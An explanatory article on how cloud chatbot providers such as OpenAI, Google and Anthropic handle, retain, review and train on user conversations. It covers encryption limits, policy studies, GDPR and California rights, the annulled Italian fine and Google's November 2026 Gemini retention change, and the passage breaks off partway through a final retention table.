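# Privacy of conversations with cloud-hosted language models: retention, access and what users understand

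## What happens to a message sent to a cloud-hosted chatbot

A cloud-hosted chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, uses a language model that runs on a company's servers, so every message leaves the user's device. The company that operates the chatbot (the provider) receives the message, computes a reply and usually keeps a record of both. The provider's terms set how long it keeps that record, whether it trains later models on it and who may read it.

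In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examine the privacy policies of six American developers and point out that a chat can disclose far more context about a person than a web form or a search query. Users also share documents, photographs and voice recordings.

The terms depend on the type of account. An individual on a free or paid plan has a consumer account. An organisation that buys access for its staff has a business account, and its commercial terms usually exclude training on its conversations by default. Software developers can reach the same models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to the model.

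The alternative to a cloud-hosted model is a local model, which runs on the user's own hardware, so the text need not leave the user's machine. People often confuse "local" with "open-weight". Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds), including a company that then offers the model through a website. A person who types into that website is using a cloud-hosted model.

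Suppose a woman with a consumer account attaches a PDF of her blood test results and types, "My ferritin is 9. Is that why I'm so tired?" The PDF also contains her name, her date of birth, the clinic's address and eleven other results.

### Encryption on the way, and where it stops

Before the message leaves her laptop, her browser and the provider's server agree on secret keys, which the browser uses to encrypt the text. They do this using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects online banking. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the July 2026 edition of the standard from the IETF, the body that sets the internet's technical rules, gives the protocol's main purpose as providing "a secure channel between two communicating peers". Somebody who runs the café's Wi-Fi can tell that she has connected to a chatbot and roughly how much data she sent,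 but can't read the ferritin result.

Encryption in transit protects a message between the user's browser and the provider's server. The server has the keys and decrypts the message on arrival. On its *Security & privacy* page, OpenAI accurately promises encryption "in transit between you and OpenAI", but that protection ends when the message reaches the company's server.

The provider has to decrypt the message for an ordinary chatbot to work. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) gives the formal reason. Encryption counts as secure only if someone who has the encrypted text and knows its length cannot guess any function of the content meaningfully better than chance. A sensible answer to a question about ferritin is a function of that question, so if a model could produce a readable answer from the encrypted message without the key, the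 encryption would not be secure.

Unlike chatbot providers, messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp don't need to process the content of messages, so they can use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device encrypts each message so that only a secret key on the recipient's device can unlock it. The platform relays the message but cannot read it, and an insider at the platform or a thief who copies its servers gets only scrambled text.

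It is not entirely clear whether the term "end-to-end encryption" could apply to a chatbot. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), an expired draft that never became a standard, proposes that a system loses confidentiality if anyone can decrypt the content at an intermediate point. A chatbot's server is arguably not an intermediate point, since the user is writing to it, and on that reading ordinary TLS is already end-to-end encryption. However, the draft describes an "end" as a user or a user's devices, and a company's data centre fits neither description well. The dispute is mostly about wording, because the provider holds the plain text on either reading.

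The same thing happens to an end-to-end encrypted message when its recipient gives it to a chatbot. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) quotes security specialists who agree that the plugin leaves Apple's encryption intact. It searches the messages after the Mac has decrypted them.

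Providers also advertise encryption at rest, which means they scramble the data on their disks. This helps if somebody steals a disk, but the provider can still get at the chat because its systems must unscramble it to display it later. Some business customers hold the master key themselves. Even then, according to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, OpenAI asks the customer's key service to unlock a working key and decrypts the data with it.

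OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was seriously considering encryption for some chats but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). That November, OpenAI put "client-side encryption" on its long-term roadmap and said it would make conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI", which suggests that its existing encryption does not do this. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces a passage showing that the plan also keeps automated detection of safety problems, with the most serious cases going to a small team of people. Software would therefore still have to examine the readable text. Another approach, confidential computing, processes the text inside protected hardware designed to keep the machine's operator out.

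### Building the prompt and computing the reply

The readable message is only part of what goes into the model. By default, the model starts each request with no record of the one before. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history every time, and OpenAI describes its text requests as "independent and stateless". (Anthropic is testing a feature that holds the conversation on its servers between requests.) To continue a conversation, software feeds the growing transcript through the model again at each turn. If the woman asks an hour later whether to take iron tablets, the lab report normally goes through again as well.

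These instructions are for developers. Consumer apps may differ in detail, but they have to do the same thing. An app typically puts the provider's own standing instructions first, then the earlier messages, then anything it draws from memory. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from October 2026, lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. So when she asks a one-line question about ferritin, the prompt might also include the fact that she is vegetarian, taken from a chat about recipes in March.

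The PDF adds much more. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system converts each page into an image, extracts the text, and gives Claude both. Anthropic estimates that the text of a typical page takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two pages would come to 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, not counting the images, compared with perhaps fifteen or twenty for her question. Almost everything the provider receives in this exchange is material she never typed, including her name and date of birth.

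The model then computes its reply token by token. Engineers call this stage inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged, so answering a question about her ferritin level does not add it to the model. That information could enter the model later if the provider uses the conversation in another round of training. Knodel and colleagues describe a loop in which text that providers collect during inference goes back into training. But the provider has to decide separately to do this, and its terms can rule it out.

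Automated safety checks may run on the prompt, the reply or both. Many are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as fraud or self-harm. Users rarely see the result, though Anthropic tells developers who use its API which policy category led to a refusal. A question about tiredness and iron would normally pass, but a person may read a message that trips a check. The checks can also use earlier conversations. In *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, OpenAI reserves the right to use information from earlier chats for limited safety purposes, even when the user has turned memory off.

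### The log and its copies

The provider writes the exchange to a conversation log, which holds prompts, replies, uploads and attached details such as account, time and device. The model retains nothing by itself, so the user needs a stored record to resume the chat. The log usually holds more than is needed to resume a chat. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, dated 13 October 2026, covers the model's intermediate "thinking steps", device identifiers, crash data and location. Google says it reduces the location's precision to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before storing it with a chat.

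The log does not have to be stored on the provider's servers. OpenAI told *Fortune* that ChatGPT's desktop app stores conversations on the user's own computer by default. The model still runs in the cloud, so the user's text has to reach OpenAI's servers before ChatGPT can answer it.

By now the lab report may exist in several places. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the chat, and according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (November 2026), deleting the chat does not delete such a file. A saved memory ("has low iron") can also remain after the conversation it came from is deleted. OpenAI also stores content on the systems of outside service providers. A record deleted from the main system can remain for a while in backups, the spare copies a provider uses to recover after a failure.

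The retention period is how long a provider keeps a log before deleting it. A provider may keep a log for longer after de-identifying it, which means removing names, account links and other identifiers. OpenAI's usual deletion schedule, for instance, does not apply to chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. How much de-identification protects a user depends on what the provider removes. Removing the link to the woman's account would still leave the name at the top of her PDF. Even without the name, a colleague who knew her clinic and the date of her test might recognise her.

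### Four questions about one chat

People ask whether a chat is "private", and the word runs together four questions that have separate answers.

- **Is the chat visible in the history?** This concerns only what the app displays to the user. As Knodel and colleagues note, a platform can keep chat logs that its users cannot see.
- **Does the provider store it?** This concerns the log and its copies, whatever the app displays.
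- **Does the provider use it for training?** Training use means adjusting the weights of later models with the conversation. Under an opt-out arrangement it goes ahead unless the user refuses. Under opt-in the provider needs the user's agreement first.
- **Who may read it?** Human review is the reading of conversations by the provider's staff or contractors. They may do it to improve the model, but also to investigate abuse, so a refusal of training use does not necessarily end it.

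Google can store a Gemini chat and let people read it even when the chat is excluded from the user's activity record and from model training. Suppose the woman has a personal Google account and turns off the "Keep activity" setting before asking her question. Under the rules Google published on 26 October 2026, the new chat does not appear in her activity record, but Google stores it with her account for 72 hours. Google does not train its models on the chat unless she submits feedback. Human reviewers may still read it to help protect Google, its users and the public.

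The exception for feedback is easy to trigger without thinking. If a user reports a bad answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads. Trained staff review this material, and Google can use it to develop its products and keep it for up to three years.

Many providers offer a temporary chat, sometimes called "incognito", that doesn't appear in the user's history but that the provider still stores for a limited time. The name may lead users to assume that a chat they can't see has been deleted. Users may also wrongly expect that opting out of training will remove chats from their history. When a user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT, OpenAI stops using new conversations for training, but they can still appear in the history.

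## Finding the terms and legal rights that apply to a conversation

Providers rarely answer those four questions on one page. The answers for a single chat may be spread across the company's privacy policy, a separate product notice, several help pages and the app's settings screen. To find them, a user first needs to know which product they are using, what type of account they have and which country's version of the terms applies.

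The product matters because many companies can offer the same model. Someone may use Claude in Anthropic's own app or in a homework helper whose developer pays for the API. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the clause that excludes the second case from Anthropic's privacy policy. In that case, Anthropic is only a "data processor", a company that handles text on another company's instructions. The homework company is the "controller", which decides what happens to the text, so the user should read that company's policy.

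The terms that apply to a conversation depend on whether the account is consumer or commercial, and sometimes on whether the plan is free or paid. In 2025 the French provider Mistral told users that it trained on free users' conversations but not on paying users'.

Users can easily read the wrong privacy terms for their country. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and xAI, which makes Grok, moved its European privacy rights into an addendum in February 2025. Searching a policy for the name of a law may also miss the relevant section. OpenAI renamed its section on "California privacy rights" to "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced explicit mentions of the California act with "local law".

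The woman with the blood test and the personal Google account would start with Google's main privacy policy, then read the Gemini Apps Privacy Notice and its help pages, and finally check the "Keep activity" switch in her own account. She needs the last step because the help pages describe the defaults, and only the switch shows what she has chosen. Christakis (2026) compares five chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and observes that the details with the most practical effect are often in help pages and on-screen prompts, not in the privacy policy.

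She should save a copy of each page and record both the date printed on it and the date she read it. According to King and colleagues, most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to its subsidiary pages. If two current pages conflict, she would be wise to assume that the less protective one applies until the provider says otherwise.

### Six American developers in 2025

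King and colleagues carried out this search for Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. They chose these companies because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The researchers also cite an estimate that the six companies together hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. Some of this material was too general, so they also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. In total they collected 28 documents, including six from OpenAI: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages.

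The team then coded the documents by hand, and a second member checked each person's coding. They avoided using a language model because they didn't trust one to be accurate. Most of their categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which they consider the most comprehensive privacy law in the United States and which applies to all six companies. They added some categories from European law and others for practices specific to AI.

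The CCPA requires a company's privacy policy to describe its data practices comprehensively. In nearly every case, the researchers found practices in the secondary documents that the company had left out of its main policy. They say they struggled to piece the documents together themselves.

The paper's first table covers five practices. A dash means "Not Specified", either because a company's documents omit the practice or because their wording is ambiguous.

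| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Personalises chats | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows accounts at ages 13–18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

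The second table covers the sources of training data. Here "No" means that the company explicitly rules the source out.

| Source of training data | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats and replies | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uploaded documents | – | – | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Uploaded images | – | – | No | Yes | – | – |
| Chats annotated by people | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
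| User feedback | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Public web pages | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed data | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Data from the company's other products | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The preprint contradicts the tables in several places. Its abstract says that all six developers appear to train on chats by default, as does the abstract in the King and colleagues conference record of October 2025, but the first table has a dash for Amazon. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in Nova, in which Amazon said that it might review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The default is therefore documented for five companies and reasonably inferred for Amazon.

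King and colleagues write that every developer appears to keep some chats indefinitely, but their table has a "Yes" for only three. The text may include exceptions, such as chats kept for safety investigations, while the table shows only the ordinary rule, though King and colleagues don't say so.

The text also groups Google with Meta as companies that offer no clear way to opt out of training, although the table records an opt-out for Google. Christakis suggests a likely explanation. Gemini users could opt out by turning off "Keep activity", but they then generally lost the ability to return to old chats, which many users would not expect.

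The body of the paper correctly describes Anthropic's 2025 change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, but a footnote reverses the two.

The entries on uploads are the least reliable. According to the text, Amazon, Google and OpenAI may train on uploaded files, but the table confirms this only for Google. The text also lists Google among the companies that may train on uploaded images, although in the table Google rules this out. Amazon's minimum age is inconsistent too, since the text gives it as thirteen but the table shows no accounts for teenagers. A user who wants to know what happens to an uploaded lab report has to read the provider's current page instead of relying on this paper.

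The abstract says that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google said that it did so for users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, but the researchers inferred the practice at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI from the lack of any separate rule for teenagers.

These slips don't affect the paper's better-supported findings that terms are scattered across documents and that companies treat consumers and business customers differently. Consumers who didn't want their chats used for training had to find an opt-out setting, if there was one, while business customers typically didn't need to. Only Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from chats before training.

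### How the documents change

King and colleagues captured privacy policies at roughly one moment, while Tao and colleagues tried to reconstruct their whole history using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They gathered 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, covering eleven providers in five countries up to August 2025. The 74 policy versions come from nine of those providers. For Google and Meta, the researchers used only AI-specific pages because the companies' main policies cover so much besides AI.

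A program split each policy into sentences and compared each version with the next. It recorded an old sentence as modified if the new version had a sufficiently similar one, and as deleted if not. It recorded the remaining new sentences as additions. This produced 3,463 edits. Two of the researchers sorted the edits by subject and agreed on 92.8% of them before discussing the rest.

The policies averaged 3,346 words, or about 15 minutes of reading, excluding supplementary pages. They were 53.6% longer than the 2019 average of 2,178 words for websites and other software. This comparison probably overstates how unusual chatbot policies are, because privacy policies had been growing for two decades. Tao and colleagues say they use the older figures as a benchmark, not a control group. They also cite a 2018 average for popular software that is nearly as long, at about 3,200 words.

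The median chatbot policy in 2025 scored 15.7 years of American schooling on the researchers' readability formula, close to the end of a university degree, compared with 13.2 for general software in 2019. About three quarters of sentences in the chatbot policies contained at least one vague word such as "might" or "sometimes", compared with 72% for general software in 2021. Chatbot policies were therefore only slightly vaguer on this measure, which can't distinguish a harmless "sometimes" from one that conceals a practice.

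The timing of the edits is more useful to someone checking which terms apply to a chat. Many edits coincided with product launches, and they were concentrated in the sections on data collection and on particular countries. In December 2023, when it launched a product, Mistral replaced a statement that it did not collect "private or customer data" with a description of its data collection. Changes that followed a regulator's intervention tended to take longer. xAI, for example, added a European section nearly three months after the Irish regulator took X to court. Tao and colleagues do not treat this timing as proof of cause, but a new feature is still a good reason to reread the terms.

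In a more recent comparison, Christakis collected policies, help pages and screenshots for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek between 1 and 23 February 2026. He found that all five providers trained on consumer chats by default, reserved the right to have people read them, and made some kind of promise not to sell user data. Such a promise still allows a provider to share chats with cloud companies, review contractors and customer-support firms that work for it, as Christakis points out in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, a summary published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

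His study doesn't cover business accounts, the API, voice, users under 18, Copilot or Meta AI, and he didn't audit the companies' internal practices. His main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training or advertising, short retention and technical limits on staff access. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *New Study* announces the same research, so neither it nor the IAPP article adds independent evidence.

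### The rights behind the terms

In some places, users have legal rights that a provider's terms cannot remove. The broadest are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people in the European Union (EU) even when they use a free service from a company based outside the EU.

Under Article 15, the right of access, a user can ask for a copy of their personal data and ask why it is used, who receives it and how long it will be kept. In 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients, not just categories such as "service providers". Article 17 lets people have data erased in certain circumstances, for instance when the company no longer needs it. Article 21 lets them object to some uses, including those based on "legitimate interest".

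Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is consent, which a person can withdraw at any time. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use the data without asking. King and colleagues report that every company in their sample that referred to the GDPR claimed legitimate interest as a basis for collecting data.

To rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, a company has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The Board accepted that training a model on personal data could pass the test, depending on facts such as whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used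 this way.

Providers can argue that real conversations improve the product for everyone, but King and colleagues object that a business model's need for a lot of data does not by itself justify taking it. The expectation test is a particular problem for chatbots because someone asking about a blood test may not think of the question as training material.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. How this rule applies to default training on chats that contain medical details remains unsettled. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would, among other things, confirm legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, but they were still pending in mid-2026.

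If a user objects to a use of their data, the company must stop that use unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the user's interests. An opt-out switch is a quick way to get much the same result for future chats, but a written objection can also cover conversations the company already holds.

California's law works differently. King and colleagues list six rights for its residents:

- to know what a company has collected about them;
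- to delete it;
- to correct it;
- to opt out of its sale or sharing;
- to limit the use of sensitive information, which includes health data;
- to receive equal treatment after using any of these rights.

None of the six is a general right to refuse training. The act defines "sharing" narrowly, roughly as disclosing data for advertising that follows people across different services. A provider that trains its own model on its own logs may therefore be neither selling nor sharing data, the two things a Californian can opt out of. The right to limit the use of sensitive information might help with some health chats, but it has exceptions.

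### One request, with dates

Suppose the woman lives in Spain, asked her ferritin question in ChatGPT and wants to see the record before OpenAI deletes it. She should make the access request first, because a successful deletion would leave little to inspect.

On Tuesday 8 December 2026 she writes from the email address on her account, using the contact route in OpenAI's European privacy policy. She asks for her prompts, replies and uploads, any saved memories, the feedback she has given, the details attached to each chat, the recipients of her data and the retention periods. She also asks whether OpenAI has used the chat for training. The company can't normally charge her, but it can ask for more proof of identity if it reasonably doubts who she is.

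The provider has one month to respond to the request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or there are many requests, but it must tell the user within the first month and explain why. A different timetable applies to the same request from a Californian.

| Step | Under the GDPR | Under California law |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | 8 December 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| Company confirms receipt | No separate deadline | 22 December (10 business days) |
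| Company responds | 8 January 2027 (one month) | 22 January 2027 (45 days) |
| Latest date with an extension | 8 March 2027 | 8 March 2027 |

The copy arrives on 8 January and includes the chat, the PDF and a saved memory that she has low iron. On Monday 11 January she asks OpenAI to erase all three and objects to their use in training. The company must erase the data "without undue delay" unless an exception applies, and tell her by 11 February what it has done. It can keep material it needs for a legal claim or must retain under another law, but it should explain any refusal. If it has removed her identity from a copy of her data and can no longer tell which record is hers, it may be unable to act on that copy.

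Deleting the chat from the log also would not change a model that OpenAI had already trained on it. In Opinion 28/2024, European regulators declined to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and a 2024 amendment to California's law recognises that an AI system can contain personal information. Neither gives her a practical way to find out whether the model retained anything from her lab result. Opting out of training before she typed the question would have protected her better.

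If OpenAI missed the deadline, she could complain to the Spanish regulator, which would normally work with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for OpenAI. A Californian could complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general. The division of work among European regulators decided the best-known case about ChatGPT.

### The Italian fine and other regulators' actions

On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the 2024 order in which Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

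The Garante had adopted the order on 2 November 2024. It concluded that OpenAI had begun processing personal data without first identifying a legal basis for training, had a deficient privacy policy and did not check users' ages. It also faulted the company for not reporting a data breach of 20 March 2023 and not running an information campaign that the regulator had already ordered. The Garante ordered OpenAI to pay the fine and run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

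OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds, and the court decided the case on the first alone. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment takes the lead on processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI Ireland on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal case twenty days earlier, and it imposed the fine almost nine months after the recognition.

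The Garante argued that the change affected only continuing infringements, whose files it had sent to Dublin, and that it could still punish infringements that were already complete. The judge rejected this distinction. A 2019 opinion of the European regulators said that such transfers "mainly" concerned continuing infringements, and she did not read "mainly" as "only". She held that the date of the final decision determined which regulator was in charge, and by then it was Ireland's. She also noted that other national regulators had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

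*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticises the court's reading and warns of an enforcement gap when a company launches a product. The worry is reasonable, since a company could release a chatbot across Europe and choose its lead regulator after the complaints begin. On the court's reading, though, the case should continue in Ireland. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish regulator will now deal with the allegations.

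In March 2026 an appeal was still possible and the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In June ADVANT Nctm described the Italian chapter as closed "for now". Work written before the judgment, including the study by Tao and colleagues, treats the fine as still in force.

The Garante's earlier intervention, a temporary ban on ChatGPT in Italy from 30 March 2023, had more practical effect. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. Much of the later action in Europe has concerned public posts rather than private chats. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and went to court to stop X using public posts to train Grok. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer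 notices and better ways to object. X agreed to stop permanently, but the regulator's *Annual Report 2025* lists a new inquiry into X's use of European users' data for AI training.

Italy has continued to act against chatbots. Its ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. In July, the Garante fined the American operator of Character.AI €158,000, partly because of deficiencies in its privacy notice, according to *AI*, a news agency report from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The company had also been late to appoint a representative in the EU. If it had no recognised establishment there, the Rome judgment would not have prevented the Garante from fining it, because the one-stop shop applies only once a company has such an establishment.

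## Working out how long a conversation is kept

How long a provider keeps a chat depends on what the user and the provider's staff have done with it. The provider may erase a chat within a month of the user deleting it, but can keep a copy for years if a reviewer has read it.

The table gives the retention periods for consumer accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. "Temporary" includes Claude's incognito chats and any Gemini chat with history turned off.

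| Chatbot and date of rules | Saved chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Chats a person has reviewed | Feedback | Chats flagged for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (November 2026) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No separate period | No separate period | Longer if security requires it, no limit given |
| Gemini (October and November 2026) | 18 months by default | About 2 months, backups up to 6 | About 2 months, previously 72 hours | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years | Longer if security requires it, no limit given |
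| Claude (autumn 2025, temporary chats November 2026) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | No separate period | Up to 5 years | Up to 2 years |

The Gemini row combines Google's October notice with the change it announced on 16 November. The two-month figure for deleted chats comes from Google's general retention policy, which covers all its products. On its help page about deleting Gemini activity, Google promises only to start the deletion process immediately.

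Сизов (2026) reports the 30-day period for Claude's incognito chats in the Ukrainian-language *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*. Dellinger (2026), in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*, applies the same figure to Claude conversations in general, but the Anthropic help page he links to is about incognito chats. The other Claude periods come from Anthropic's consumer rules as of autumn 2025, which also let Anthropic keep chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them.

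The available figures for other chatbots are too old to rely on for a chat held today. In 2025 Microsoft stored Copilot chats for 18 months by default, and King and colleagues recorded that Meta kept Meta AI chats indefinitely. Someone who uses Copilot, Meta AI, Grok or DeepSeek should check the provider's current pages for all six periods, because a company that deletes most chats within 30 days may keep feedback for much longer.

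Services differ in how long they keep saved chats by default. ChatGPT sets no expiry date, so a person who never deletes anything may still have chats from years ago on OpenAI's systems. Archiving a chat tidies the list but doesn't shorten how long the chat is kept. Gemini deletes saved chats after 18 months by default, and the user can change this to three months, 36 months or never.

### Temporary chats

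OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats in ChatGPT, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days "for safety purposes". A user who closes the chat without saving it can't reopen it.

ChatGPT users must choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message in a temporary chat, and they can't switch later. A personalised temporary chat can draw on saved memories, custom instructions and plugins. If the woman with the blood test chose this version, ChatGPT might still mention that she is vegetarian. Neither version adds to her saved memories.

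Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, so the 30-day retention limit no longer applies. OpenAI may then train on the chat if the user's account settings allow it. ChatGPT may also save a PDF the user uploaded to the Library, its store of files.

The 30-day limit also applies only to OpenAI's own copy. Some GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, can send information to outside companies. Those companies follow their own privacy policies and may keep the information longer, even if it came from a temporary chat.

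Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for the same period as chats with history off. It stores both "with your account", so they are not de-identified during that time. A user can't delete a chat she had with history off before the period ends, because the chat doesn't appear in her activity record.

### What outlasts deletion

When a user deletes a saved ChatGPT chat, it disappears from their account immediately and OpenAI's support staff can't restore it. OpenAI still has the chat at that point and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat or needs to keep it for security or legal reasons.

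Under the exception for de-identified chats, OpenAI can keep a copy of a chat indefinitely if it separated the copy from the user's account before the user deleted the chat. Otherwise, the copy should be deleted with the rest. The user can't tell which has happened. Google has a similar rule for anonymised data, which it can create from Gemini chats to improve its services regardless of the user's Gemini settings.

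Google and OpenAI also give no maximum period for data kept for security or legal reasons, so a user whose chat is flagged by mistake in a safety check can't work out when it will be deleted. Google, for example, keeps some data for longer for "legitimate business or legal purposes", such as preventing fraud and abuse. Longer retention makes sense for an account under investigation, since a scammer could otherwise destroy the evidence by clearing the history. Anthropic's 2025 rules set limits of up to two years for a flagged chat and up to seven for its safety classifier scores. A legal hold can override the whole schedule. In 2025, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

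Human reviewers read some Gemini chats to judge the answers and suggest better ones. Google keeps these chats for up to three years, along with details such as language, device type and location, and says they "are not deleted when you delete your activity". It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a name in an uploaded lab report may still identify the user.

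A thumbs-down has a similar effect, but the user triggers it herself. When history is off, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback, so a user who dislikes an answer about train times could also send Google the medical question she asked that morning. If she wants to report a fault without sending private material, she can wait more than a day, reproduce the bad answer in a new chat with invented details, and report that answer.

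Deleting a chat may also leave related material behind. In ChatGPT, a file in a project (a folder of related chats and documents) stays until the user deletes the file or the project. OpenAI keeps a document uploaded as background knowledge for a custom GPT until the user deletes the GPT. Google keeps some information, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until they delete their Google account.

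### Google's change of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that it would keep Gemini chats for about two months, up from 72 hours, when the user had turned history off. Temporary chats also moved to the longer period, according to International Business Times' *Google Extends Gemini Chat Retention To Two Months, Even With History Off* (2026).

In the same announcement, Google introduced settings that let users refuse training and still keep their history. Until then, the "Keep activity" switch had controlled both, so people who refused training lost their history, along with Gemini's connections to Gmail, Google Drive, Maps, Photos and several other services.

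Press reports disagree about Gemini's defaults. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, writes that history and training are both off by default. According to Сизов, this is true only for people who had already turned "Keep activity" off, and history stays on for everybody else. His version is more plausible, because "Keep activity" was on by default for adults, so McNeal's version would mean that Google was switching off history for most users. Сизов adds that people with history on can decide separately about training, but he doesn't say whether that setting starts on or off for them. They can check this in their settings.

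Google said the update would reach users worldwide over the following weeks. Dellinger noticed that on 17 November Google's privacy page already listed the two-month period, while the setting in the app still showed 72 hours. During the rollout, the setting's name is a clue to which rule applies, since the new one is called "History". But it is safer for someone who still sees "Keep activity" to assume that Google will keep a new chat for two months, the longer of the two periods.

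Google gave safety as its reason. In its blog post, it said AI systems were getting smarter and it was investing in measures to protect users and Gemini. It said it would use the stored chats to reply to users, process their feedback and "protect Google, its users, and the public". The post doesn't describe a particular kind of abuse, but the protective measures in Google's October notice include detecting fraud, reviewing suspicious activity and updating the classifiers used to identify unsafe requests.

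Nearly all of these purposes already applied to the 72-hour period. HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection* quotes an earlier statement from Google that it needed three days of chats to provide the service, "maintain its safety and security" and handle feedback. Google has therefore not explained why it now needs to keep these chats for about 20 times as long. It declined to comment when Gizmodo, which published Dellinger's article, asked about the reasons. Сизов reports that Google also didn't answer questions about what had prompted the change or whether it would affect how staff access and review conversations.

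*The Register*, in an article that lamplighter (2026) reposted in *Opting Out of Gemini Tracking?*, also criticized Google's post announcing the change for leaving out the old 72-hour limit. The criticism is fair, because a person who read only the post would learn that Google keeps chats for about two months when history is off, but could easily mistake this for a new protection. The post opens by promising "more control", which makes that misreading more likely.

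The change also removes a practical reason for turning history off. Under the old rule, a chat with history off was due to be erased after three days, much sooner than a saved chat that the user had deleted. Now both are due to be erased after about two months.

### A chat on 1 March, deleted on 10 March

Suppose the woman asks about her ferritin in an ordinary saved chat on 1 March 2027 and deletes the chat on 10 March, and that the rules in the table above still apply. What remains depends on the provider, and on whether she pressed thumbs-down or a reviewer read the chat before she deleted it.

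In the next table, "gone" means the provider should have deleted the chat under its ordinary rule. "May remain" means the rules allow the provider to keep a copy, though it may already have deleted the chat.

| Provider and case | 10 April 2027 | 1 June 2027 | 10 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, deleted only | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| ChatGPT, thumbs-down | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ChatGPT, read by a reviewer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
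| Gemini, deleted only | May remain | Backups only | Gone |
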